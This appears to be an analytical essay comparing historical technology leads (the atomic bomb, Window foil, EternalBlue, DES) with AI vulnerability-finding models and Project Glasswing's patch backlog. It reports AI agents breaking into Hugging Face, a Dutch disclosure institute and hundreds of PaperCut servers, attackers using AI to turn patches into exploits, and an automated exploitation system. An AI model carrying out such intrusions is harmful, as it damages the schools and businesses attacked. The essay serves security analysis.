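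The United States added errors to the civilian GPS signal, while giving its armed forces an accurate one, until it chose to stop in May 2000. By then, civilian users could cancel most of the errors using fixed ground stations, so the restriction withheld little accuracy from anyone who could afford the equipment.

The date for drones is the least precise in the table because simple armed drones spread much sooner than advanced ones. In War on the Rocks, the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli doubted other commentators' claims that China had caught up with the most advanced American drones.

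### The atomic bomb

American analysts expected the US monopoly on the atomic bomb to last much longer than it did. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), they thought in October 1946 that the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most likely one. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. That test came 14 months after the July 1948 estimate, which had put the most likely date about five years away.

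The analysts' main mistake was to rely too much on estimates of the Soviet uranium supply. The United States had nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2%. The Americans and British bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment for processing it. The analysts calculated from prewar geological surveys that the Soviet Union had too little ore for a large programme. They didn't know that it was already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

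The analysts had evidence that the calculation was wrong. A chemical engineer at a factory in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the factory was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the whole United States was making 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, and 30 tons was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts worked out that the Soviet Union seemed to be building two large reactors, but then rejected that conclusion because they believed it didn't have the ore.

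They also assumed that the Soviet programme would take about as long as the American one. But the Soviet Union had German scientists, spies in the American project, and the US government's published 1945 account of the work. It also had what Steury calls the incalculable advantage of knowing that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they started.

Historians usually treat these forecasts as a failure, but Fay (2014) argues that intelligence estimates are not meant as predictions. The estimates look better when judged by the earliest date they gave instead of the most likely one. According to a June 1947 report, the Soviet Union could have a bomb by January 1950 at the soonest, if it worked as fast as the United States had. The test came four months before that and almost four years before the most likely date, so a government that planned for the worst case would have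 been nearly right.

If the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb a year or two earlier, American officials might not have known at once that their nuclear monopoly was over. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* reports that an interim network for detecting nuclear tests was running routinely only by the spring of 1949.

It is hard to say how much the United States gained from its atomic monopoly. For four years no other country could answer an American atomic attack in kind, but the Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and it did not accept the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The bomb may have discouraged an attack on Western Europe, but CIA analysts at the time thought such an attack unlikely anyway, so the United States may not have gained much from this. It built more bombs during those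 years but could not protect its cities, because nobody knew how to stop an atomic attack.

### Radar-jamming foil

During the Second World War, both sides used radar to find enemy bombers. Bomber crews could confuse it by dropping strips of aluminium foil, which the British called Window. Each strip produced an echo like an aircraft's. One packet of the American version could look as large as a B-17 bomber on a radar screen, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Fred Whipple Figured Out How to Hide Airplanes From Enemy Radar* (2023).

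Britain delayed using Window, strips of foil that blinded radar, because it feared that the German air force would copy it and use it against British radar during its own raids, according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*. Germany could have copied it very quickly, because the first raid would scatter strips across the country for anyone to pick up, measure and reproduce. Britain also had no effective way to counter the foil.

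Winston Churchill authorised the use of radar-jamming foil on 23 July 1943, according to IEEE AESS's *History Column*, and the air force dropped it over Hamburg that month with devastating effect. The foil was still just as easy to copy, but the Allies had gained the upper hand in the air, so they expected to benefit more from using it and suffer less if Germany copied it.

Germany already had the same idea, which it called Düppel. According to Wikipedia's *Chaff (countermeasure)*, the German air force chief, Hermann Göring, had banned its use for the same reason that Britain had delayed, so for more than a year both sides knew the technique and neither used it. *Düppel considerations*, which summarises a wartime German document, mentions a conference of professors in January 1942 on how to counter such interference. British bomber crews were flying without the foil to keep it secret from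 people who were already working on how to counter it.

The delay may still have been sensible, even though the British were wrong to think that Germany needed to learn the trick from them. Once British bombers had used Window, Göring had no reason to keep his ban. If Britain had used it in early 1942, German bombers could have replied with Düppel while they were still a serious threat to British cities.

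Software makers face a similar difficulty when they publish a patch, because attackers can learn from it.

### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) used a tool called EternalBlue to break into computers through a flaw in some versions of Microsoft Windows. In *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a 2017 Washington Post report that appears in the Daily Herald, one former employee called the intelligence the tool produced "unreal", and another said using it was "like fishing with dynamite".

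The agency used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. Early on, the tool often crashed the computers it attacked, which could have exposed it, so a senior supervisor had to approve each target. Some officials wanted to warn Microsoft because the US government also ran the vulnerable software. One of the former employees said that if a target had discovered the tool and used it against the United States, "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable".

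In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the agency's other hacking tools. It is still unclear how the group got them. Officials decided that the stolen tools had lost much of their intelligence value and that the agency should alert the affected companies. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April.

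On 12 May criminals began using EternalBlue in WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files, demanded a ransom and spread to other machines by itself. It disrupted British hospitals, Russia's interior ministry and Brazilian tax offices. SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry* reports that it infected more than 300,000 computers. In June another destructive program, NotPetya, exploited the same flaw, according to The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017).

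The American government had first access for more than five years, but Windows users had only about two months to protect themselves, from the patch in March to WannaCry in May. The earlier years didn't help them because nobody had told them or Microsoft about the flaw. The US military and some other American institutions did become safer during those years by replacing especially vulnerable software, and the Post's report suggests that the damage in the United States would have been far worse if the tool had leaked in 2014.

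The Conversation's *Should spies use secret software vulnerabilities?* argues that many more users would have been protected if the agency had told Microsoft five years earlier. This seems right, if only because people replace a lot of computers in five years. But WannaCry infected machines whose owners had not installed an existing patch, so earlier disclosure would not have protected everyone. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon official, thought the disclosure process itself had worked and blamed senior officials for not telling the public how serious the flaw was.

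Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, said that disclosing every software flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". That argument supports keeping some flaws secret, but it is weaker when a country's own hospitals and armed forces use the flawed software. The agency both defended American computers and attacked foreign ones, and in this case it used its early knowledge of the flaw mostly for attack.

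### A secret that did protect the public

The early history of differential cryptanalysis, a way to break codes, is the closest case in the table to a success for defenders with first access. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM's cipher became an American national standard, DES, in 1977. Coppersmith, one of the designers, reveals in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that they knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974.

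To use the method, an attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES mixes the same secret key into both messages, so when the attacker looks only at the difference between them, the key cancels out:

(message A + key) − (message B + key) = message A − message B

(The cipher combines bits slightly differently from ordinary addition, but the cancellation works the same way.) The attacker can then predict how some differences will probably pass through the cipher's 16 rounds of scrambling. If the encrypted pair shows the predicted difference, the attacker can work back to parts of the key.

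IBM's team designed the scrambling so that any such prediction would almost always fail after that many rounds. It did not explain the design, because after discussions with the NSA it decided that explaining it would reveal the method and weaken the American lead in code-breaking. Academics worked out the method between 1988 and 1990. By then DES had been a standard for over a decade, and breaking it this way would have taken about 160 trillion chosen messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

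Coppersmith was defending his own work, but others can check the most important part of his account. Researchers had discovered several of the design rules by studying the cipher, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who published the attack on DES, calculated the 160 trillion figure themselves.

The protection reached everyone who used DES, including banks that had never heard of the attack, but not people whose ciphers came from designers who didn't know the secret. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* says that FEAL, a cipher developed by the Japanese company NTT, prompted the first version of their attack. The secrecy also made many people suspect that DES had a hidden weakness the government could exploit.

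British government codebreakers kept public-key cryptography secret over roughly the same years. It lets two people communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed the idea in January 1970. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) gave a practical method, in which the receiver multiplies two prime numbers and sends the result to the other person. American academics published the idea in 1976 and a very similar method in 1977.

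GCHQ admitted its earlier work only in 1997, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie*. It had kept that work secret for about 20 years after outsiders made the same discovery. Both cryptographic secrets ended because outsiders took an interest in the same problems and solved them, not because of a leak.

### Why some technologies are harder to copy

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) tries to explain why some military technologies spread quickly and others hardly at all. He argues that to adopt an innovation, a country or group needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. His adoption-capacity theory predicts that an innovation will spread slowly if it is expensive or disruptive to adopt, and most slowly if it is both.

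The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb was money, so a government willing to pay could have one in four years. Once EternalBlue was public, it required neither much money nor organisational change, so a few criminals could download it and use it the same day. Horowitz's theory works less well where nobody can measure an organisation's capacity to change. He used the age of terrorist groups to estimate their flexibility, but critics writing in H-Diplo/ISSF argued that size would be a better measure.

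The theory also supports the IAPS researchers' warning that attackers may adopt an AI capability faster than defenders, because a criminal gang has much less to reorganise than a hospital.

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that modern weapons are difficult to copy, disputing Horowitz's view that specific technologies are not. It compares Germany's success in matching British battleships before the First World War with China's struggle to match American stealth fighters a century later. Germany caught up faster, although it had fewer ways than China to learn what its rival was doing.

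They attribute the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and has about 300,000 now, and each can interfere with others in ways that engineers discover only by testing. An imitator therefore needs laboratories, factories, skilled workers and past experience, which they call absorptive capacity, to use what it learns about someone else's design. Soviet spies obtained information about how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to copy them.

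The imitator also needs tacit knowledge, which people gain by experience and cannot fully write down. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. The engineers who built the first stealth aircraft learned hundreds of such details by trial and error, and a stolen blueprint doesn't contain them all.

Stealth fits this explanation well. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), by the same two researchers, describes how a Soviet physicist published the basic theory in 1962 and how Russia and China examined an American stealth aircraft that came down in Serbia in the 1990s. China has also spied on the American programmes since the 2000s. Still, in 2019 no other country had a stealth bomber like the American B-2 or a fighter equal to the F-22. China did have a stealth fighter by then, which the researchers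 compared with an American aircraft from the 1980s.

Export controls and intellectual property law may also have slowed China. Robert Farley argues in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) that both keep technology from spreading, and that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade. His objection has some support, since Germany did not face modern export controls when it copied British battleships. But the controls on nuclear equipment after 1945 were strict, and the Soviet Union still tested a bomb only four years after the United States did, so complexity probably explains a good deal of the difference.

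### Whether AI models have the same protection

Governments kept their lead in a technology longer when rivals didn't know it existed, couldn't get the materials, lacked the unwritten know-how, or had no commercial reason to develop it. AI models have some of this protection while a company is training them and much less afterward.

The NSA could keep EternalBlue to itself partly because outsiders didn't know it existed, and the same kind of secrecy helped IBM and the NSA keep differential cryptanalysis. AI companies usually reveal their models' existence themselves. Anthropic said publicly what Mythos Preview could do on the day it announced the model, since it could hardly warn people about a danger without describing it. Rivals then knew that such a model was possible, just as the Soviet Union knew after 1945 that an atomic bomb was possible. Companies can keep quiet about models they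 use only internally. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's internal research model because its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, and the United States has restricted their export. A shortage of chips probably slows a rival trying to train a large model. But the Soviet Union learned to use poor ore, and AI developers can also make progress with fewer resources, as Zhipu did when it improved its model's hacking without training a new base model. Anyone who uses a rival's chip count to predict when it will catch up could repeat the mistake that American analysts made with uranium, especially if they ignore other evidence, as the analysts ignored the calcium.

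Restricting chips also protects a finished model much less than restricting uranium protects a bomb design. A country that stole the plans for a bomb still had to find uranium and build the factories. Someone who copies a model's weights needs only enough computers to run the model, a small fraction of what its developer needed to train it.

AI differs most from stealth in the role of unwritten know-how. Gilli and Gilli quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Training a leading model probably involves many judgements that engineers learn by experience and never publish, so this know-how may well protect a company's ability to build its next model. It doesn't protect the current model, because a thief who copies the weights doesn't need to understand how anyone made them.

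In this respect the weights are much more like EternalBlue than like an aircraft. The Post noted that criminals would have needed time and talent to build a weapon if the Shadow Brokers had revealed only the flaw. Instead, the group published working tools that even a novice could use. An open-weight model that writes exploits likewise lets its users produce them without learning how.

A country that captured one F-22 could not build the next model. Likewise, someone who stole the weights of Mythos Preview would not know how to train its successor, and the stolen copy would become less useful as defenders fixed the flaws it could find.

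Commercial demand shortened some of these leads and would probably shorten an AI lead even more. Gilli and Gilli note that stealth has no application in many commercial industries, so private companies had little reason to solve its problems. Cryptography also had little commercial use until banks and other businesses needed it, and academics then reinvented and published what GCHQ had kept secret. AI companies build models that write and check code because customers pay for them, and a model that is good at this is often good at finding flaws too. A government could forbid its own companies to sell such a model, but companies elsewhere would still have customers for one.

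So the long monopoly on stealth is a poor guide to how long an AI company can keep a capability to itself. Software and cryptography are closer comparisons, and their leads in the table lasted about 4 to 16 years. Current AI lags are far shorter, at several months. Few people were looking for the older secrets, while several companies are now spending heavily to build the same kind of model.

### Secrets that are missing from the table

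The table omits any technology that a government has kept completely secret, so the typical lead may have been longer than these cases suggest. Former NSA director Keith Alexander said that the agency reports about 90% of the flaws it discovers to the companies responsible. If that is right, it keeps roughly one in ten. The public has heard of very few of these, and EternalBlue is in the table because someone stole it.

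The table could easily be missing cases. If GCHQ had not published its papers on public-key cryptography, everyone would still believe that American academics invented the idea in 1976, and the table would not include GCHQ's lead. The start dates could also be too late. IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, but somebody else may have known about it earlier and said nothing.

Other gaps make leads look longer than they were. Historians have less reason to write about a military secret that lasted three weeks than one that lasted ten years. A second country may also have had the technology without anyone noticing. If the German papers on Düppel had not survived, Britain would seem to have had the foil to itself until July 1943.

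These errors run in both directions and nobody knows how large they are, so an average of the dates in the table would mean very little. The reasons particular leads ended are more useful because they don't depend on a complete list. For example, a stolen tool that works for anyone who downloads it will spread quickly, regardless of how many other tools were never stolen.

The same gap affects what people know about AI today. Researchers can test the models that companies release, but a government or company may have a more capable one that it has never mentioned, and it may not disclose that model even if asked. After Coppersmith revealed what IBM had known in 1974, Shamir challenged him to say that the company had not found any stronger attacks on DES since then. According to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Coppersmith chose not to answer.

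## Whether defenders can turn a lead into protection in software

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has fixed it and users have installed the fix. AI has sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them or installing the fixes. By November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged tens of thousands of possible flaws in open-source software, but the company's public records listed only a few hundred fixes.

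### One flaw from discovery to installation

One of the PHP flaws that became public in October 2026 shows how much work follows a discovery. If a PHP program reaches its memory limit while PHP is setting up some internal data, PHP leaves the data unfinished, and later code uses it as if it were complete. An attacker who arranges this carefully can corrupt the server's memory and run their own code there without logging in.

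@IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*, which follows the PHP developers' own review, traces the flaw back to 2024, when a developer noticed signs of it while fixing problems found in a security audit. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and other problems looked more urgent. The possible fixes risked breaking existing programs, giving attackers a way to crash servers, or forcing add-on maintainers to change their code. The developers couldn't agree on a fix, and the work stalled.

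The security company Calif began a new audit on 30 July 2026 and on 11 August reported a way to take over a server through this flaw. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported another route on 24 August. The flaw had seemed too obscure to worry about for two years, but three groups had now found ways to reach it within two weeks.

The developers then had to confirm the reports. AI tools, including Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Daybreak Red, helped them check whether attacks worked, but people still judged each report and chose the fix. The developers also had to handle more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce.

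The patch came out on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report, even though the developers had made it their top priority. The Tom's Hardware article *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* reports that the PHP Foundation, which oversees the language, has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors.

Website owners then had to install the patch. Those who rented space on a shared server had to wait for their provider to do it, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the developers no longer supported. For those versions, the developers published minimal source-code fixes, which somebody still had to build into a working version. Many teams that installed the patch struggled to confirm that it had worked, because version numbers were unreliable and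 outside scans flagged some patched servers as vulnerable and missed some vulnerable ones.

### What Glasswing had found and fixed by May

Project Glasswing ran into the same problem with thousands of flaws. On 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity (called "serious" below). Most partners had each found hundreds in their own software. Anthropic did not say how many the partners had fixed in total, though Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

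Anthropic gave much more detail about open-source software, where it had scanned more than 1,000 projects itself.

| Open-source flaws that Claude rated as serious | Number by 22 May |
|---|---|
| Found by Claude | 6,202 |
| Assessed by outside security firms or Anthropic staff | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
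| Patched | 75 |

The rows are not a strict sequence because some maintainers asked for reports that nobody had checked, which included 175 flaws that only Claude had rated as serious.

Maintainers had patched 75, or 14%, of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had told them about. If reviewers keep confirming Claude's findings at the same rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 findings will turn out to be serious, and the 75 patches cover about 2% of those. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the dashboard's totals for flaws of every severity as 1,596 disclosed in 281 projects and 97 patched, or 6%.

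These percentages understate how many flaws maintainers would eventually fix. Anthropic was still early in the 90 days it gives maintainers, and it expected many more patches soon. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to look for those patches itself. The 2% figure is especially unfair to maintainers because it counts thousands of flaws they had not yet heard about.

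But Anthropic acknowledged that the numbers were also low because there were too few people to do the work. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, check that no fix already exists and write a detailed report. A maintainer, who may be a volunteer already sorting through worthless AI-written reports, then has to design a patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Schneier's complaint about undisclosed data also covered the patches. He wrote in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that there was "something fishy about the data". Anthropic has a good reason to withhold some details, because describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers.

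Anthropic does offer outsiders a partial check. For each open-source finding it records on a public ledger, it publishes a hash, a short string calculated from the full report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how anyone can recalculate the hash once the report is public. If the hashes match, Anthropic has not altered the report since it recorded the finding. This makes it hard to invent findings after the fact, but it can't show that an unpublished finding is real. It also doesn't verify the flaws that partners say they found in their own products, which make up most of Anthropic's headline number.

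### What the ledger showed in November

Six months later, most of the fixes Anthropic expected had not appeared on its ledger. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who has followed the ledger since it began, calls the result "a staggering failure". VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings by 2 November, of which 7,349 were on the ledger and 217 had a fix. That was only 15 more fixes than Garrity (2026) had counted in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

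Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the 5,083 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, the ledger listed 4,866 of these as not yet fixed. The other 217 had been fixed. Garrity thinks an error in the ledger inflates the number reported, so the true share may be somewhat higher. Fixes amount to about 0.6% of all findings, but that is a less fair measure because the findings include every crash or suspected flaw that Claude flagged, before anyone checked it.

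That is lower than the 6% in May, perhaps because Anthropic had sent many more unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them. The number of these reports rose from 1,129 in May to nearly 5,000 by October. Excluding the newer reports leaves the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed by 22 May, whose 90 days ended in August at the latest. Even if all 217 fixes were for those flaws, less than 14% of them had been fixed.

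The ledger probably misses many fixes, though. Garrity searched public advisories and Linux code changes and found 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed. If maintainers had fixed all 442 and every one came from the May group, the share fixed would be 28%. Unannounced fixes could raise it further, but reaching even half would take many of them.

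Garrity also noticed that duplicates on the ledger had jumped from 2 to more than 1,600 since September. He sees this as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, which suggests that the jump came from Anthropic finding the same flaws more than once. Anthropic marks findings that match already known issues as withdrawn, a label it also uses for retractions and edited entries. Only 419 findings had that label.

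The backlog exists mainly because checking is slow. Anthropic said in October that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of some 29,000 candidates. Even if they had done all of that work since the April launch, the other 23,000 would take nearly two more years at the same pace, and Claude keeps adding candidates. Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, a service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. This gets reports out faster but gives more work to maintainers, who were already short of time.

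Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, has assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. He rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. By contrast, outside firms confirm 94.2% of the findings they review. Other AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly, so curl may be an unusually bad case. The 94.2% figure also includes duplicates and real flaws that a maintainer chose not to fix, so it overstates how many useful reports maintainers receive.

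Commercial software is probably patched faster, because companies can change their own code without waiting for a volunteer. Customers using Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Glasswing has therefore probably helped users of large companies' products much more than users of volunteer projects, but the partners have not published figures that would confirm this.

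### How conversion time compares with attackers' speed

Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. That average could only include flaws that maintainers had already patched, so it probably leaves out the slowest ones. Installing a patch takes longer, with a median of 43 days, up from 32, according to Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, as cited by The Costa Rica News.

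Together these make roughly eight weeks, though the sum adds an average to a median and the two cover different flaws. Even on the shortest estimate, the first Glasswing partners had a lead of about five months, which is easily long enough. A defender can therefore turn a lead into protection against any one flaw, but the lead runs out while other flaws are still waiting for someone to check them, before anyone starts on a patch.

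Attackers can often act much faster than defenders. The annual *M-Trends* report from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimates the average time attackers take to exploit a flaw. The Costa Rica News says this estimate fell from 63 days in 2018 to under seven days in 2025. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) gives the latest figure as minus seven days, so the news site may have lost the minus sign. The news site also gives seven days as Verizon's figure for 2025.

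The average can be negative because some attackers start exploiting a flaw before it is public. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, found that the Interlock ransomware group began exploiting a flaw in Cisco's firewall software 36 days before Cisco disclosed it. Enough cases like that can outweigh the flaws that attackers exploit only after disclosure.

Infosecurity Magazine reports another estimate, from a dashboard called the Zero Day Clock, that the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from one week in 2025 to one day in 2026. The dashboard's forecast of a one-minute average in 2027 seems to be little more than an extension of the trend.

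The Zero Day Clock counts only flaws with confirmed attacks, and attackers never exploit most flaws. VulnCheck knows of attacks using just two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but attackers would also leave the flaws alone if defenders had patched them in time. The number therefore does not show whether Glasswing found dangerous flaws. When attackers do exploit a flaw, they usually start well before the typical organisation has finished updating.

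Defenders can also protect systems without patching them. Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec wants organisations to measure how quickly they can limit the harm from an attack instead of how quickly they patch. An organisation can block a type of request or take a system offline within minutes, if somebody is there to decide. When AI agents broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure in September, defenders detected the attack after 19 minutes. The response began 19 hours later, and containing the attack took another nine hours.

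### How a patch helped attackers break into PaperCut

Attackers can learn where to look for a flaw by comparing a program before and after a patch. Many used to wait for someone more skilled to publish a working exploit. AI now lets them work one out from the patch themselves, according to DonanımHaber's *PHP açıklarına yönelik saldırıların günler önce başladığı ortaya çıktı*.

The clearest example is an attack on PaperCut, printer management software used by schools and businesses. GreyNoise, a company that watches attackers through a network of decoy systems, reconstructed the attack almost minute by minute. PaperCut published a security advisory on 27 August 2026. At 14:44 UTC on 31 August, an attacker who was probably a Russian speaker downloaded the advisory and the software's unpatched and patched versions.

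By 15:54 the attacker had used AI to compare the two versions, and was developing exploits and testing them on servers in Africa. The attacker then built a practice network with a vulnerable copy of PaperCut. At 18:39, just under four hours after starting, they broke into a real organisation in Australia. By 21:00 they had administrator rights over its whole Windows network.

The next morning, the attacker set hundreds of AI agents on a list of targets. The agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of 2 September, they had compromised at least 440 copies of PaperCut at 395 organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half were in education.

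Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* gives a second account, based on files the attacker left exposed. The files include notes in which the AI agents recorded what they had finished, what had failed and what to try next.

The agents used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, inside OpenAI's coding program Codex. They may not have needed a model as capable as Mythos Preview, because they could already find the flaws from the patch. Defenders' head start can therefore end before attackers get an equivalent model. Defenders use the better model to find a flaw, the software's maker publishes a patch, and attackers use the patch and a weaker model to write an exploit. GLM-5.3 similarly wrote exploits for Firefox from published fixes.

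GreyNoise saw the attacker gain administrator rights over the whole network at only 12 organisations. The number is low partly because the attacker had not yet followed up many of the break-ins, though a Cloudflare firewall also stopped at least one attempt. At some of the 12, the attacker used two Windows flaws from 2021 that the organisations had never patched.

Other attackers are automating patch comparison. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* describes a system that Google found on an exposed server in November, next to data stolen from victims. The system's AI agents could compare code before and after a patch, write exploits and carry out attacks without a person approving each step. Google did not show that all of the system's exploits worked.

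Defenders can learn from patches in the same way. In April, cPanel, which makes web-hosting software, released a patch for a flaw that let people in without a password. The hosting security site rfxn describes taking the patch apart that evening to write more precise firewall rules. It had little time to use them before others could attack, because a working exploit was public 27 hours after cPanel's first notice.

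### How word of the PHP flaws got out

Attackers may not need the patch to find an exploit. Schneier quotes a maintainer of the programming language OCaml who discovered that his own AI agents could find one "just by knowing roughly what it was about". He could have used it well before the patch was public. According to a reader of Schneier's blog, the maintainer also said that small projects like his had no access to the most capable models, and asked Glasswing to let his team in.

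This makes it risky to tell anyone about a flaw before the patch is ready, but PHP's developers had to give the patch in advance to companies that package PHP so that everyone could update at the same time on 22 October.

On 17 October, someone tried to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's decoy systems. CJ Moses, Amazon's security chief, reported the attempt four days later, on the day the patch came out. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the flaws. Somebody may have leaked them, or the attacker may have found them independently, as Calif and OpenAI both did in August.

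On 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to spread online. One of the people who posted them, a self-employed consultant, later apologised and said his contact had told him nobody had asked for secrecy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day. That evening, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working.

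Chainguard, one of the companies with an early copy of the patch, released software that included it at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before everyone else could update. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports the PHP Foundation's complaint that attackers could now analyse the fix. Chainguard's chief executive said he had talked to several other researchers first, and had released the fix to the public as well as to his customers.

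Chainguard's release can't have caused the earliest attempts that day. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that Amazon's decoys recorded an exploit around 02:00, more than five hours before the release. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the official announcement and hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it.

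Firewall rules can reveal a flaw too. Fastly, a company that protects websites, explains in *PHP2Shell* that attackers can send test requests to a large network, see which ones it blocks, and infer what the new rule is looking for. Fastly was criticising an unnamed company for switching on its protection before the agreed date, so it may have had a commercial interest in saying this. A company that knows about a flaw before that date has to choose between protecting its own customers early and keeping the flaw secret for everyone else.

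So far, the PHP flaws have done much less damage than people feared. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Many organisations, including London's Metropolitan Police, had protected themselves by taking their websites offline. Most modern systems also place a program's data at random positions in memory, which makes this kind of attack much harder. A researcher quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* said this is why most of the published exploits don't work reliably on real systems.

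That may not last. ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update* reports that VulnCheck has written an exploit that works on several PHP versions despite the memory protection. Anyone running an old version still has the flaw, and attackers now know about it.

### Who gains and who loses when defenders publish a fix

The effect of an early discovery depends on how quickly each user updates. Suppose a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in April and the maker publishes a patch on 1 June. Attackers turn the patch into an exploit by 2 June. Without the early discovery, they would have found the flaw on 1 September, using their own equivalent of Mythos Preview.

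A company that installs the patch on the first day is never exposed, but one that takes the median of 43 days is exposed for six weeks, starting in June. Without the early discovery, the slower company would have been safe until September, when attackers would have had the flaw before any patch existed. If the maker noticed the attacks at once and took two weeks to write a patch, and the company again took 43 days to install it, the company would have been exposed for about eight weeks. The early discovery therefore starts its exposure three months sooner but shortens it by about two weeks.

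A clinic that never updates, and plans to replace its computers on 31 December, is worse off because it is exposed for seven months instead of four. It also probably faces more attackers, because anyone can study a patch, while people who find a flaw themselves usually keep it secret.

The example assumes that attackers would have found the flaw in September anyway. If they would never have found it, the patch creates the only danger, and everyone who updates late is worse off. Publishing fixes therefore makes most sense for flaws that attackers were likely to find soon, and for software that updates itself. For software that people rarely update, makers may need to help users install the patch when they publish it.

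### What data would show whether Glasswing prevented break-ins

Nobody has shown that Glasswing reduced the number of break-ins. Comparing the number before and after April would not show whether it did, because attackers were also getting better AI during those months, so break-ins could rise even if Glasswing had prevented thousands of them.

A better test would compare open-source projects that Anthropic scanned early with similar projects that it scanned later. If attackers exploited fewer flaws in the first group between the early and late scans, the scanning probably helped. Anthropic would have to publish the date of every scan, including those that found nothing. It would also have to explain how it chose the order, because starting with the projects that attackers target most would make Glasswing look less effective than it was.

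Researchers would also need to know when each flaw got a patch, what share of users had installed it each week, and when the first attack came. The two exploited flaws that Garrity found would be a good place to start. If attacks on a flaw began before its patch came out, defenders were too slow to fix a flaw they already knew about, but if they began afterwards, the patch itself may have helped the attackers.

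Anthropic could use the ledger to find more cases like these. Whenever attackers exploit a new flaw in open-source software, Anthropic could check whether it had already recorded that flaw, and publish the answer along with the report behind the hash. Each match would show that defenders had a lead but didn't use it in time.

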